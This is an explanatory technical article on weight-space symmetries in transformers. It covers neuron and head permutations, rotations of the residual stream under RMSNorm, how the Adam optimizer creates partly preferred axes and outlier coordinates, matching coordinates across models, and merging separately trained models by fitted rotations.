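If activation vectors are rows, an MLP layer computes σ(xW₁)W₂. Suppose σ is ReLU and we replace W₁ with W₁A for some invertible matrix A, so the hidden neurons' inputs change from z = xW₁ to zA. The next matrix can undo this for every input only if each new neuron's output is a weighted sum of the old outputs ReLU(zᵢ). Such a sum bends only where some zᵢ crosses zero, so it can't reproduce a neuron that mixes two old ones, such as ReLU(z₁ + z₂), which bends along the line z₁ = −z₂. Each column of A must therefore have a single nonzero entry, and that entry must be positive because ReLU(−z₁) is not a multiple of ReLU(z₁). This means A can only permute the neurons and scale them by positive factors.

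A gated neuron allows more changes of coordinates because its activation σ(g)u is proportional to u. Multiplying its weights w_up by any nonzero number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, include this rescaling in their list of exact transformer symmetries. If the number is −1, the neuron's activation changes sign. The same gated neuron could therefore appear in two training runs with a correlation of −1, and a matching based only on high positive correlations would miss it.

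Weights can't fully absorb a rotation of the hidden activations (*GaugeQuant*, 2026). Engineers who want to rotate these activations, for example to store them with fewer bits, have to compute the rotation as an extra step whenever the model runs (*ConQuR*, 2026).

### Attention heads

An attention layer moves information between tokens through several parallel heads. In each head, a matrix W_Q turns one token's vector x into a query, and W_K turns another token's vector y into a key. Their dot product, xW_QW_Kᵀyᵀ, determines the first token's attention weight on the second. The head averages the vectors yW_V using these weights, and W_O maps the result into the residual stream. The layer adds up its heads' outputs, so the order of the heads makes no difference.

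Within a head, the queries and keys matter only through their dot products. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W_Q with W_QM and W_K with W_KM⁻ᵀ, the inverse transpose, because

(W_QM)(W_KM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_QMM⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ.

Averaging is linear, so a second invertible matrix can be inserted between W_V and W_O in the same way. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate a theorem that, apart from exceptional weights, two attention layers that compute the same function differ only by a reordering of heads and these invertible maps.

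The coordinates of a query or key are therefore arbitrary, and so are the angles between keys. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If we divide the second coordinate of every key by 10 and multiply the second coordinate of every query by 10, the dot products between queries and keys stay the same. But the two keys become (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), with a cosine similarity of 0.995. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) raises this problem for KeyDiff, a method that uses cosine similarities between keys to decide which tokens a model can drop from its memory. KeyDiff could drop different tokens from two copies of a model that compute the same function.

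Rotary position encoding, which many current language models use, removes most of the freedom in queries and keys. It groups their coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The dot product becomes xW_QRW_Kᵀyᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. M and its inverse now cancel only if MRM⁻¹ = R at every distance, so M cannot mix pairs that rotate at different speeds. Within a pair, M can only rotate and scale, because no other invertible matrices commute with rotations of the plane.

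That leaves one angle and one scale per pair, so a head with 128 dimensions has 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. Tran and colleagues prove that no other freedom remains between queries and keys, again apart from exceptional weights. The angles between key vectors are still arbitrary, because each pair can have its own scale. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom because rotary encoding does not act on them. In models where several query heads share one set of keys and values, those heads must also share one change of coordinates for the values.

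### Rotating the residual stream

Before a block of a transformer reads from the residual stream, it usually normalizes it. Many current language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its d entries:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d) = √d · x/‖x‖.

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, so QQᵀ is the identity. Then ‖xQ‖² = xQQᵀxᵀ = ‖x‖², and therefore

RMSNorm(xQ) = √d · xQ/‖xQ‖ = √d · xQ/‖x‖ = RMSNorm(x)Q.

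Real implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. The proof still holds, because the denominator depends only on the vector's length.

Trained models usually multiply each normalized coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain, and a rotation would mix coordinates with different gains. If D is the diagonal matrix of gains and W is the next weight matrix, the model computes RMSNorm(x)DW. We can replace W with DW and set all the gains to 1 without changing the result, as long as we do the same for every matrix that multiplies the same normalized vector. *SliceGPT* (2024), which compresses language models by deleting rows and columns of their matrices, and *QuaRot* (2024), which runs them with 4-bit numbers, both absorb the gains this way before rotating the model.

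We can now apply the rotation throughout the model. The embedding matrix E becomes EQ, so the stream starts as xQ. Each matrix W that reads from the stream becomes QᵀW, which gives the same result because RMSNorm(xQ)QᵀW = RMSNorm(x)W. Each matrix W that writes to the stream becomes WQ, so an update u becomes uQ. The stream after the block is then xQ + uQ = (x + u)Q, and the same argument applies to the next block. The final matrix, which turns the stream into predictions, is also multiplied on the left by Qᵀ, so the predictions stay the same.

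As a two-dimensional example, take x = (1, 7), whose root mean square is 5. RMSNorm gives (0.2, 1.4), and gains of 2 and 1 turn this into (0.4, 1.4). A neuron with incoming weights (3, 1) receives 3 × 0.4 + 1.4 = 2.6. Absorbing the gains changes its weights to (6, 1), and it still receives 6 × 0.2 + 1.4 = 2.6. Now rotate the stream with

Q = [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]].

The stream becomes xQ = (−5, 5), which RMSNorm turns into (−1, 1). The neuron's weights become (2.8, 5.4), so it receives −2.8 + 5.4 = 2.6, as before. If the neuron has a ReLU and writes along (1, −1) in the original model, the stream there becomes (3.6, 4.4). In the rotated model, the neuron writes along (1.4, 0.2) and the stream becomes (−1.36, 5.52), which equals (3.6, 4.4)Q. If we had rotated the model without absorbing the gains, the neuron would have received 1.0 instead of 2.6.

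All layers have to share the same Q because each update is added to the vector already in the stream. If the two were rotated differently, their sum would not be a rotated copy of the original. Standard transformers don't apply a rotation in their skip connections, the paths that carry the old vector past each block, but *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that each layer could have its own rotation if one were added there.

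This single Q still allows far more than reordering. A rotation of d dimensions has d(d−1)/2 continuous parameters, or about 8.4 million for Llama 3.1 8B, where d is 4,096. The d! permutations, about 10¹³⁰²⁰ for the same model, are only isolated points among these rotations. A randomly rotated copy of a model with 4,096 dimensions would make the same predictions as the original. But if the coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the copy would score only about 0.06 against the original under permutation matching, by the formula for random rotations given earlier.

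Matching hidden-layer neurons by their activations avoids this problem, because Q cancels before it reaches them. Matching them by their weights is less reliable, because those weights change with Q.

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before dividing. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so LayerNorm does not commute with a general rotation, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. We can avoid this problem by subtracting the mean earlier. Multiplying a vector x by C = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is a column of ones, removes its mean, and LayerNorm without gains or biases equals RMSNorm(xC). If we multiply every matrix and bias that writes to the stream by C, the stream always has zero mean, and RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm exactly. We then fold LayerNorm's gains and biases into the next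 layer's weights and biases.

### Signed permutations when the gains stay separate

Absorbing the gains rewrites the stored weights, which can be inconvenient for anyone who wants to copy a list of coordinates or a weight update between models. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out which rotations remain if the gains stay separate. The rotated model needs a new diagonal matrix of gains D′ that satisfies DQ = QD′. Comparing the entries in row i and column j gives

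γᵢQᵢⱼ = Qᵢⱼγ′ⱼ,

where γᵢ and γ′ⱼ are the old and new gains. Wherever Qᵢⱼ is not zero, the two gains must be equal. If all the old gains differ, each column of Q can have only one nonzero entry, and that entry must be 1 or −1 because the column has length 1. The only rotations left are signed permutations, which reorder the axes and may flip the sign of each one. There are 2ᵈd! of them. The gains move with their coordinates but do not change sign.

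Two coordinates can mix only if their gains are equal in every normalization layer. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public models. In one layer, as many as 345 coordinates shared a gain, but no two had equal gains in all layers, so signed permutations were the only rotations available.

LayerNorm excludes most sign flips as well. Subtracting the mean from (1, 2, 3) gives (−1, 0, 1). If flipping the first coordinate's sign were a symmetry, doing so before subtracting the mean would give (1, 0, 1). Instead, (1, 2, 3) becomes (−1, 2, 3), and subtracting the mean gives about (−2.33, 0.67, 1.67). Flipping all the signs together works because the mean flips too. LayerNorm therefore allows only the signed permutations that flip all the signs or none.

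Sweeney confirmed these rules numerically. Randomly reordering the coordinates of seven models, and flipping signs in those that use RMSNorm or a similar layer, changed their output scores by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2 changed output scores by up to 105.8.

### Recovering a known reordering

Standard permutation matching maximizes the total correlation between matched coordinates, so it fails when signs can flip. Suppose two coordinates have changed sign. Each has a correlation of −1 with its true partner and, if the coordinates are uncorrelated, 0 with the other's partner. The correct matching adds −2 to the total and the swapped matching adds 0, so the algorithm chooses the swap. Sweeney proves that, with uncorrelated coordinates and unlimited data, if at least two coordinates have changed sign, this method recovers only those that have not. With random signs,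 it recovers about half of the coordinates. Matching by absolute correlation and then reading off the signs fixes the problem.

To test this, Sweeney applied a known random signed permutation to three RMSNorm models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tried to recover it from their activations. Matching by ordinary correlation recovered 49.4% to 49.9% of the reordering, and matching by absolute correlation recovered 100%. In a smaller model, TinyLlama-1.1B, 22 tokens were enough for full recovery. Each test compared a model with a relabelled copy of itself, so the tests show that the method can find an exact correspondence, but not that separately trained models have one.

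Ignoring signs also breaks practical uses of a matching. Sweeney trained an adapter, a small set of weight changes, that let Qwen2.5-1.5B classify the sentiment of film reviews with 94.5% accuracy. The adapter was still 94.4% accurate after being moved to a relabelled copy of the model, provided the move included the signs. With the correct reordering but no signs, accuracy was 52.3%, about the same as without an adapter.

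### Models from separate pretraining runs

Sweeney also looked for a correspondence between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate pretraining runs. He fitted several maps from the first model's residual stream to the second's on one set of text, and the table shows how well each map predicted the second model's residual stream on new text. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

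| Map between the residual streams | R² on new text |
|---|---|
| Same coordinates, no reordering | −0.971 |
| Permutation | −0.742 |
| Signed permutation | −0.722 |
| Rotation | 0.146 |
| Any linear map, with a penalty on large weights | 0.467 |

R² can be negative even when matched coordinates are positively correlated. If all coordinates have the same variance and matched ones correlate at r on average, copying values across gives an R² of 2r − 1, which is negative whenever r is below 0.5. An R² of −0.722 therefore implies an average correlation of about 0.14. This is only slightly above the value of about 0.10 that the formula for random rotations gives for two identical streams of this width. For these two models, a one-to-one matching of residual coordinates captures almost none of what a linear map can find.

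The rotation fits much better but is still far from exact. Sweeney standardized the activations before fitting, and if each coordinate has its own scale, even two streams related by an exact rotation would not reach an R² of 1. The two models are also successive generations rather than runs of the same training recipe with different seeds, so training differences may explain part of the gap.

A few coordinates did correspond. Sweeney kept only those with the same partner and sign on several kinds of text, including encyclopedia articles, maths problems and code. This left 15 of 1,536 coordinates for the pair in the table and 28 of 896 for the 0.5-billion-parameter versions. In the smaller models, ten of the 28 pairs had opposite signs. Sweeney disturbed one coordinate of each of these pairs in the first model and its partner in the second, then compared the changes in the models' outputs.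 The changes correlated at 0.185 when the second disturbance had the fitted sign and at −0.010 when it did not. These correlations are weak, but Sweeney measured them on text not used to select the pairs, so they are reasonable evidence that a few signed matches are real.

The signs in a full matching are not this kind of evidence. When Sweeney shuffled the tokens so that the two models' activations no longer corresponded, 49.7% of the fitted signs were still negative.

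When Sweeney compared base models with further-trained versions of them, 96% to 100% of residual coordinates matched the coordinate with the same index. Further training evidently leaves most of the axes where they were, so matches between such models reflect their shared starting point, not independent learning of the same features.

### Whether the stream has a privileged basis

The usual claim that the residual stream has no privileged basis comes from this freedom to change coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, name LayerNorm as the one notable operation in a standard transformer's forward pass that depends on the axes. To remove this dependence, they trained a 200-million-parameter model whose RMSNorm had a single gain for all coordinates. They then applied a random rotation to the trained model. Its loss stayed at about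 3.02, changing much less than it does between training runs with different seeds.

If each coordinate has its own gain, the allowed changes of coordinates depend on how the model is written. In the stored weights, the separate gains distinguish the axes from a random rotation of them, and only signed permutations preserve this form. Absorbing the gains into the next matrices allows every rotation without changing the function the model computes. The function itself therefore does not favor any set of axes.

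The rewritten model has the same architecture, with all its gains equal to 1. However, if the original uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to predict them, absorbing the last layer's gains requires two separate matrices. Sweeney's theorem therefore limits which rotations of the stream leave the gains in a separate list, not which weights can compute a given function. The stored form can still matter during training, because an optimizer updates the stored weights and may treat their axes differently.

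Yao and colleagues draw a general rule from such cases: if a quantity changes when a model is rewritten without changing its function, it is a property of the stored weights and not of the function. The index of a residual coordinate is one example. They accept that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model, but argue that researchers need to show it is stable across seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general.

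## How training gives the residual stream partly preferred axes

Rotating a transformer's residual stream can leave its function unchanged, yet the axes of trained models differ measurably from random ones. The main reason appears to be Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so the outcome of training depends on the axes in which the weights are stored.

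Calling axes "preferred" can mean that some coordinates have unusual statistics, such as very large values, or that coordinates follow properties of the text more closely than random directions do. Permutation matching needs a different property, that the same coordinates recur in separate training runs. One of these properties does not guarantee another. For example, a coordinate that always equals 20 while the others stay near 1 has unusual statistics, but because it never varies, it carries no information about the input and can't correlate with anything in another model.

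### How Adam depends on the axes

Gradient descent replaces the weights θ with θ − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. If an orthogonal matrix Q rotates the weights, the gradient rotates with them, and the update gives Qθ − ηQg = Q(θ − ηg), the same result as rotating after the update. This holds at every step, so training a rotated model produces a rotated copy of the trained original.

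Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient. It changes the weight by −ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate (the formula omits a small constant that prevents division by zero). Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, attributes Adam's dependence on axes to the squaring, because rotating a gradient and then squaring its entries gives a different result from squaring the entries and then rotating.

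For example, suppose two weights have the gradient (4, 3) and η is 0.1. Gradient descent moves them by (−0.4, −0.3). On Adam's first step, m/√v is 1 for both weights, so Adam moves them by (−0.1, −0.1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), gradient descent moves the weights by (−0.5, 0), which is still (−0.4, −0.3) in the old axes. Adam moves them by (−0.1, 0), which is (−0.08, −0.06) in the old axes, a different direction from its original step of (−0.1, −0.1).

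Singh tested this on pairs of transformers that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, so both computed the same function. They stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices, identical at the start, differed by 56%. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that even a small rotation of the data changes the linear classifier that Adam learns.

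Gradient descent gives the residual stream no preferred axes if the initial weights are independent Gaussian values of equal variance and the normalization layers don't have a separate gain for each coordinate. This initialization makes every rotation of the weights equally likely, and training without those gains keeps every rotation of the stream equally likely.

Adam can favour directions that lie along an axis. Suppose the gradient in one direction is always 0.001, while in another it alternates between 1 and −1. If each direction lies along the axis of a single weight, m/√v is 1 for the weight with the small steady gradient, so that weight moves at the full learning rate. If both directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes, each weight's gradient is mostly the alternating one, and movement along the steady direction is about 700 times slower. Plain gradient descent would move along the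 steady direction at the same speed in both cases.

Adam does commute with signed permutations, as Singh notes, because reordering the weights reorders the squared gradients in the same way, and flipping signs leaves the squares unchanged. So even if Adam makes features more likely to align with the stored axes, it doesn't make a given feature more likely to land on a particular axis or take a particular sign. Two runs with the same features on their axes would still need a signed permutation to match them.

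### Outlier coordinates

Interest in whether the residual stream has preferred axes began after Tim Dettmers found residual coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times as large as those in other coordinates. If large features pointed in random directions, each would add only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, so no coordinate should stand out. In the 200-million-parameter model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value on at least one of about 131,000 test tokens.

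To avoid choosing a threshold, they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the coordinates x₁, …, x_d of one token's activation vector, with mean x̄, it is

kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ / [mean of (xᵢ − x̄)²]².

A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. In a high-dimensional space, the coordinates of a random direction are approximately Gaussian, and so are the coordinates of a sum of such directions. A residual stream without preferred axes should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3. Elhage and colleagues measured values far above 3. When they randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

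A single coordinate can produce a high kurtosis. If 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A high value therefore shows that the axes are not random, but gives little information about most of them. A value of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are random, because Gaussian features would give 3 even if each had its own axis.

The outliers remained when Elhage and colleagues removed the axis dependence of LayerNorm. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every layer, so that the layers' weights and the stream used different axes. The stream's kurtosis was about 3, but the activations were as heavy-tailed as before in the axes of the layers' weights. When every read and write had its own rotation, only small tails remained. Both models performed about as well as the original, so transformers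 evidently do not need axis-aligned outliers. The researchers provisionally attributed the outliers to the Adam optimizer, by elimination.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, tested this directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with two optimizers. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With SGD and momentum, it stayed near 0, although SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The result comes from one small model, and the two optimizers differ in more than their dependence on axes, though Caples and Neuhaus call it conclusive. They leave open how Adam aligns features with the axes.

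### Changing only the optimizer's axes

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test with an optimizer they call OrthoAdam. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix Q, computes Adam's averages and update in the rotated axes, and multiplies the update by Qᵀ to return to the original axes. This keeps Adam's speed but removes its bias toward the original axes.

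They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters on web text. Most of the models had a modified softmax in their attention layers. The ordinary softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so when no token is relevant, the head tends to put the weight on the first token. The modified version lets the weights add up to less than 1. In the table, perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The SGD models trained for eight times as long.

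| Optimizer | Normalization | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One shared gain | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without m) | One shared gain | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One shared gain | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One shared gain | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared gain | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared gain | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |
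| OrthoAdam | One gain per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | Modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The two models had the same architecture and nearly the same perplexity, so the fall from 140.0 to 3.0 is strong evidence that the axes Adam uses can cause outliers. The last three rows show that Adam is not the only cause. Separate gains can also bring outliers back, which is unsurprising because they too distinguish the stored axes from rotated ones.

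The effect of the ordinary softmax is harder to explain, because with a shared gain nothing in attention depends on the stream's axes. In a model that Kaul and colleagues trained for longer, OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax lowered kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 on later tokens, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 on the first token. Some step in training must still have depended on the axes, possibly the rotation Q. A full Q for a single 768 × 768 weight matrix would have about 350 billion entries, so the rotation used in practice was probably more restricted.

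The combined changes also reduced kurtosis on later tokens from 351.9 to 3.0 in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and perplexity hardly changed. Outliers make it hard to store a model at low precision because they stretch the range that a few bits have to cover. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised the ordinary model's perplexity from 13.4 to 3,577.7, but raised the modified model's only from 13.3 to 13.6.

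Later work also needed more than a new optimizer. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that trained on a trillion tokens without extreme outliers. Its developers used Muon, which does commute with the rotations Singh studied, but they also had to give each normalization layer a single gain and add a learned projection after the embedding.

### Whether outliers carry meaning

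Because the same coordinates are large whatever the input, Kaul and colleagues suspect that outliers are by-products of the optimizer and represent no meaningful feature. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), however, concludes that they generally act as a specialized module for predicting common tokens.

According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), outliers also control the scale of the other coordinates, because one very large coordinate makes RMSNorm shrink the rest. In the earlier example with 1,280 coordinates, raising the outlier from 20 to 100 would shrink the others to about 39% of their previous normalized size. Adding learned scaling factors before the normalization, which can also control this scale, reduced the largest activation in one model from 1,960 to 988.

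This account is compatible with Adam causing the alignment with the axes. A model may benefit from one very large direction, whatever its orientation, and Adam may then align it with an axis. Kurtosis cannot detect a large direction that lies between the axes, so a kurtosis of 3 does not show that a model has stopped using one.

Outliers may also appear reliably without helping to match two models' coordinates. *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which outlier patterns persisted across training runs. But two models can each have 30 outlier coordinates that respond to different things.

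### Matching residual coordinates across language models

There was little direct evidence on whether residual axes recur until de Varda and colleagues published their study in November 2026. They applied the rotation test described earlier to 12 language models from six families. Most were transformers with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, and three were Mamba models, which have no attention layers. The researchers compared Pythia-160M with each of the 11 others and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed, using 627 sentences and averaging over four depths.

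Matched coordinates correlated at 0.27 on average, and at 0.25 after a full random rotation. The mean difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The difference was positive in all 12 comparisons and about the same at every depth, from 0.020 to 0.022.

The two Pythia-160M models matched better than any other pair, with a score of 0.30, but their score fell under rotation by about as much as the other pairs' scores. So training the same architecture twice makes the models more similar in any set of axes, but doesn't make their native axes agree noticeably better.

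A fitted rotation scored far higher than the native axes in every comparison, so most of the structure that one-to-one matching could find lies along directions other than the native axes. The gap might have been even larger with more data, because the researchers had only about 376 sentences to fit a rotation of 768 coordinates, which has about 295,000 free parameters.

De Varda and colleagues also followed pairs of Pythia models through training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The average gap between native and rotated scores rose from 0.003 at initialization, which is not distinguishable from zero, to 0.014 at the end, so training evidently creates most of the preference. The gap grew at all five sizes, with the largest increase after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

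In the four larger model sizes, the native score peaked between about 500 and 2,000 steps, then dropped and only partly recovered, while the gap slowly widened. In the two largest, a similarity measure that ignores rotation rose throughout training. Two models can therefore become more alike in the geometry of their activations while their individual coordinates match less well.

### Comparisons with brains and linguistic features

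De Varda and colleagues ran the same test with brain recordings in place of the second model. They used fMRI recordings of language-processing regions in nine people reading the sentences, and matched each small volume of brain tissue (a voxel) with its most correlated residual coordinate. A full random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and the correlation fell for all 12 models in both. The correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the most reliable voxels, responses from two sessions correlated at only about 0.1.

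With all the language voxels included, the scores in the first experiment were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for a fitted rotation. In the second, they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both experiments, the native axes scored about a third of the way from the random axes to the fitted rotation.

The researchers then tested whether individual coordinates follow linguistic properties. The last column of the table gives the score of a single rotation fitted to all tasks together.

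| Property | Gain of native over random axes | Models with a gain | Score of fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Correct categories, such as caterpillars and insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

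These gains are reasonable evidence that the native axes carry some meaning. The high scores in the last column are less surprising, because a rotation can point an axis in any direction. For one property, the fitted score therefore mainly measures how well the best single direction predicts that property, and a few hundred fixed coordinates are unlikely to include that direction.

Meaning is also somewhat concentrated in a few of the native coordinates. In a regression predicting each property from all the coordinates together, a few coordinates carried more of the weight in the native axes than after a random rotation, and this held for every model. But the regression is separate from the models, so it doesn't show that later layers use the same few coordinates to detect the property.

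### Reading a small but consistent gap

The 0.021 gap is consistent, so it is probably real, but it is small. Random axes reach 92% of the native score, so matching residual coordinates one to one would work only slightly better than first replacing one model's axes with random ones.

The 12 comparisons are also not fully independent, since all of them include the same Pythia-160M model. If that model's axes are unusual, every comparison could show a gap. The results at other Pythia sizes make this less likely, but those models come from the same family.

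As with hidden neurons, the average doesn't show how many coordinates recur. If 3% of them matched at 0.95 and the rest at 0.25, that alone would produce a gap of about 0.02. Sweeney found stable partners for about 3% of coordinates in one pair of models, so a small minority may account for much of the gap. Anyone looking for shared features could use a small set of close matches, but not a slight tendency across all coordinates.

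Outliers alone could create a gap. Rotating the raw activations would mix the largest coordinates into every axis, which could worsen the matches even if all the other axes were arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues standardized each coordinate, apparently before rotating, so the size of the outliers is unlikely to explain their result.

They suggest that Adam may also be the source of the shared axes. Each output weight of an MLP layer connects one hidden neuron to one residual coordinate, and Adam scales these weights separately. A coordinate that receives most of its input from a few neurons may respond as they do. Since hidden neurons recur to some extent between models, such coordinates may recur too. The suggestion is untested, and the OrthoAdam experiments cannot settle it because those experiments measured outliers within single models, not matches between two. A direct test would be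 to train pairs of small models with SGD and a single shared gain. By the symmetry argument above, the gap between native and rotated axes should then disappear.

### Directions for concepts and for predicted words

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, August 2026) uses "axis" to mean the direction that the final matrix reads to score each possible next token, not a coordinate of the residual stream. In 12-layer models with 125 million parameters, attention layers wrote at 75 to 96 degrees to this direction at every depth, so most of what they added had little immediate effect on the prediction. These angles don't show whether concepts lie along the stream's coordinates.

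In one experiment that compared separate runs, Oskin aligned two models from different seeds by their token-scoring directions, then compared the directions that each used for concepts. These were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for random orientations and about 20 degrees for repeated measurements of one model. The two models therefore showed no similarity in where concepts lie relative to the token-scoring directions. But concepts lie mostly at right angles to those directions, so aligning the token-scoring directions may do little to determine how to rotate the part of the stream that holds the concepts. A rotation fitted to the concepts might still have aligned the models.

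Oskin also drew a random set of axes before training and added a loss term that penalized correlations between activations along those axes in the first half of the network. In the seven of eight models that trained successfully, squared correlations were 3 to 28 times smaller in the chosen axes than in the comparison sets. Accuracy on two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range, and perplexity rose only from 19.1 to 19.5. These results, like those from the rotated models that Elhage and colleagues trained, suggest that a transformer can work about equally well in many sets of axes. Any preference for the native axes is therefore more likely to be a side effect of training than a requirement of the task.

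## Merging transformers after rotating the residual stream

If the axes of the residual stream are mostly arbitrary, rotating one transformer's stream should make it merge better with a separately trained transformer than reordering the stream's coordinates would. Researchers can test this by transforming one model without changing its function, averaging its weights with the other's, and measuring the loss barrier. In small transformers, rotation removes most or all of the barrier that permutation leaves. In large transformers, the barrier also falls, but only when researchers train the transformation to lower the merged model's loss, which makes the result harder to interpret.

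### One reordering for the whole stream

In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) tested permutation matching on BERT, a 12-layer language model that learns by filling in missing words. They used all ten pairs of five public BERT models trained from different seeds. For each pair, they matched coordinates by their correlation on 100,000 sentences from books, then measured the barrier on Wikipedia text.

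Matching the MLP neurons and attention heads reduced the averaged model's perplexity almost sevenfold, but the barrier was still 3.71, and the average correlation between matched coordinates never exceeded 0.3. The researchers then reordered only the residual coordinates.

| How they chose the residual order | Loss barrier |
|---|---|
| Kept the original order | 4.95 |
| Matched activations after the embedding | 7.58 |
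| Matched activations after the last layer | 7.41 |
| Matched activations from all layers together | 7.34 |
| Matched each point in each layer separately | 9.38 |

Every fitted order of the coordinates did worse than the original order. This is odd because the models started from different random weights, so the original order should be effectively random. One possible reason is that all these averaged models are badly broken. Guessing uniformly among BERT's 30,522 tokens gives a loss of 10.3, and a model can beat that by ignoring the context and predicting common words. Unaligned weights may largely cancel when averaged, leaving a model that predicts words roughly by their frequency, while partly aligned weights may produce confident mistakes. Nobody has tested this explanation, but differences between such large loss barriers are weak evidence of how well the coordinates correspond.

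A permutation of the stream is also far more constrained than one of MLP neurons because all layers have to share it, as with a rotation. Each of BERT's 12 MLP layers has 3,072 neurons, which can be reordered independently of the other layers, allowing about 10¹¹²⁵⁷⁶ combinations in total. The stream has 768 coordinates that must follow the same order in every layer, so it allows only about 10¹⁸⁸⁴ orderings.

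Choosing a separate order at each point avoids this limit, but the skip connections then add mismatched coordinates, which changes the model's function. The barrier of 9.38 therefore doesn't show whether more freedom would help.

BERT doesn't allow an exact rotation either. It applies LayerNorm after each addition, so the gains also scale the vector that the skip connection carries and can't be folded into the next weight matrix. The rotation described earlier requires a model that normalizes only the input to each block, not the skip connection, as GPT-2 and most current language models do.

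### Fitting a rotation instead

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) replaced the shared permutation with a shared rotation in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. They first absorbed the normalization layers' gains into neighbouring weights, so that rotating the residual stream would not change the model's function.

They then collect all the weights that read from or write to the stream into two matrices, S_A and S_B, with one column per residual coordinate. They look for the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes the squared distance between S_A and S_BQ, which is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Multiplying S_B by Q does not change its size, so minimizing the distance means maximizing a sum of dot products, tr(QᵀS_BᵀS_A), as in least-squares permutation matching. The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where S_BᵀS_A = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, with U and V orthogonal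 and Σ diagonal. If Q has to be a permutation, the same objective becomes a linear assignment problem, so the two methods differ only in which matrices they allow.

If model B is a copy of A with its 512-dimensional stream randomly rotated, the best reordering of its dimensions gives B's weight vectors a cosine similarity of only about 0.16 with A's, by the formula given earlier. The Procrustes solution undoes the rotation exactly if the weights in S_B span all 512 dimensions.

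Once both models use the same residual coordinates, Theus and colleagues match the MLP neurons in each layer by their incoming and outgoing weights. They match attention heads by comparing the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O, which do not depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside a head. Reordering the neurons and heads changes the best rotation, so they repeat the rotation and matching steps until the result converges, which took about five rounds.

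This procedure, called weight matching, uses no data. Learned matching starts from its result and trains the rotation and permutations, leaving the two original models unchanged. At each step, it mixes the models in a random proportion between 40:60 and 60:40, measures the mixture's loss on training data, and adjusts the rotation and permutations to reduce that loss.

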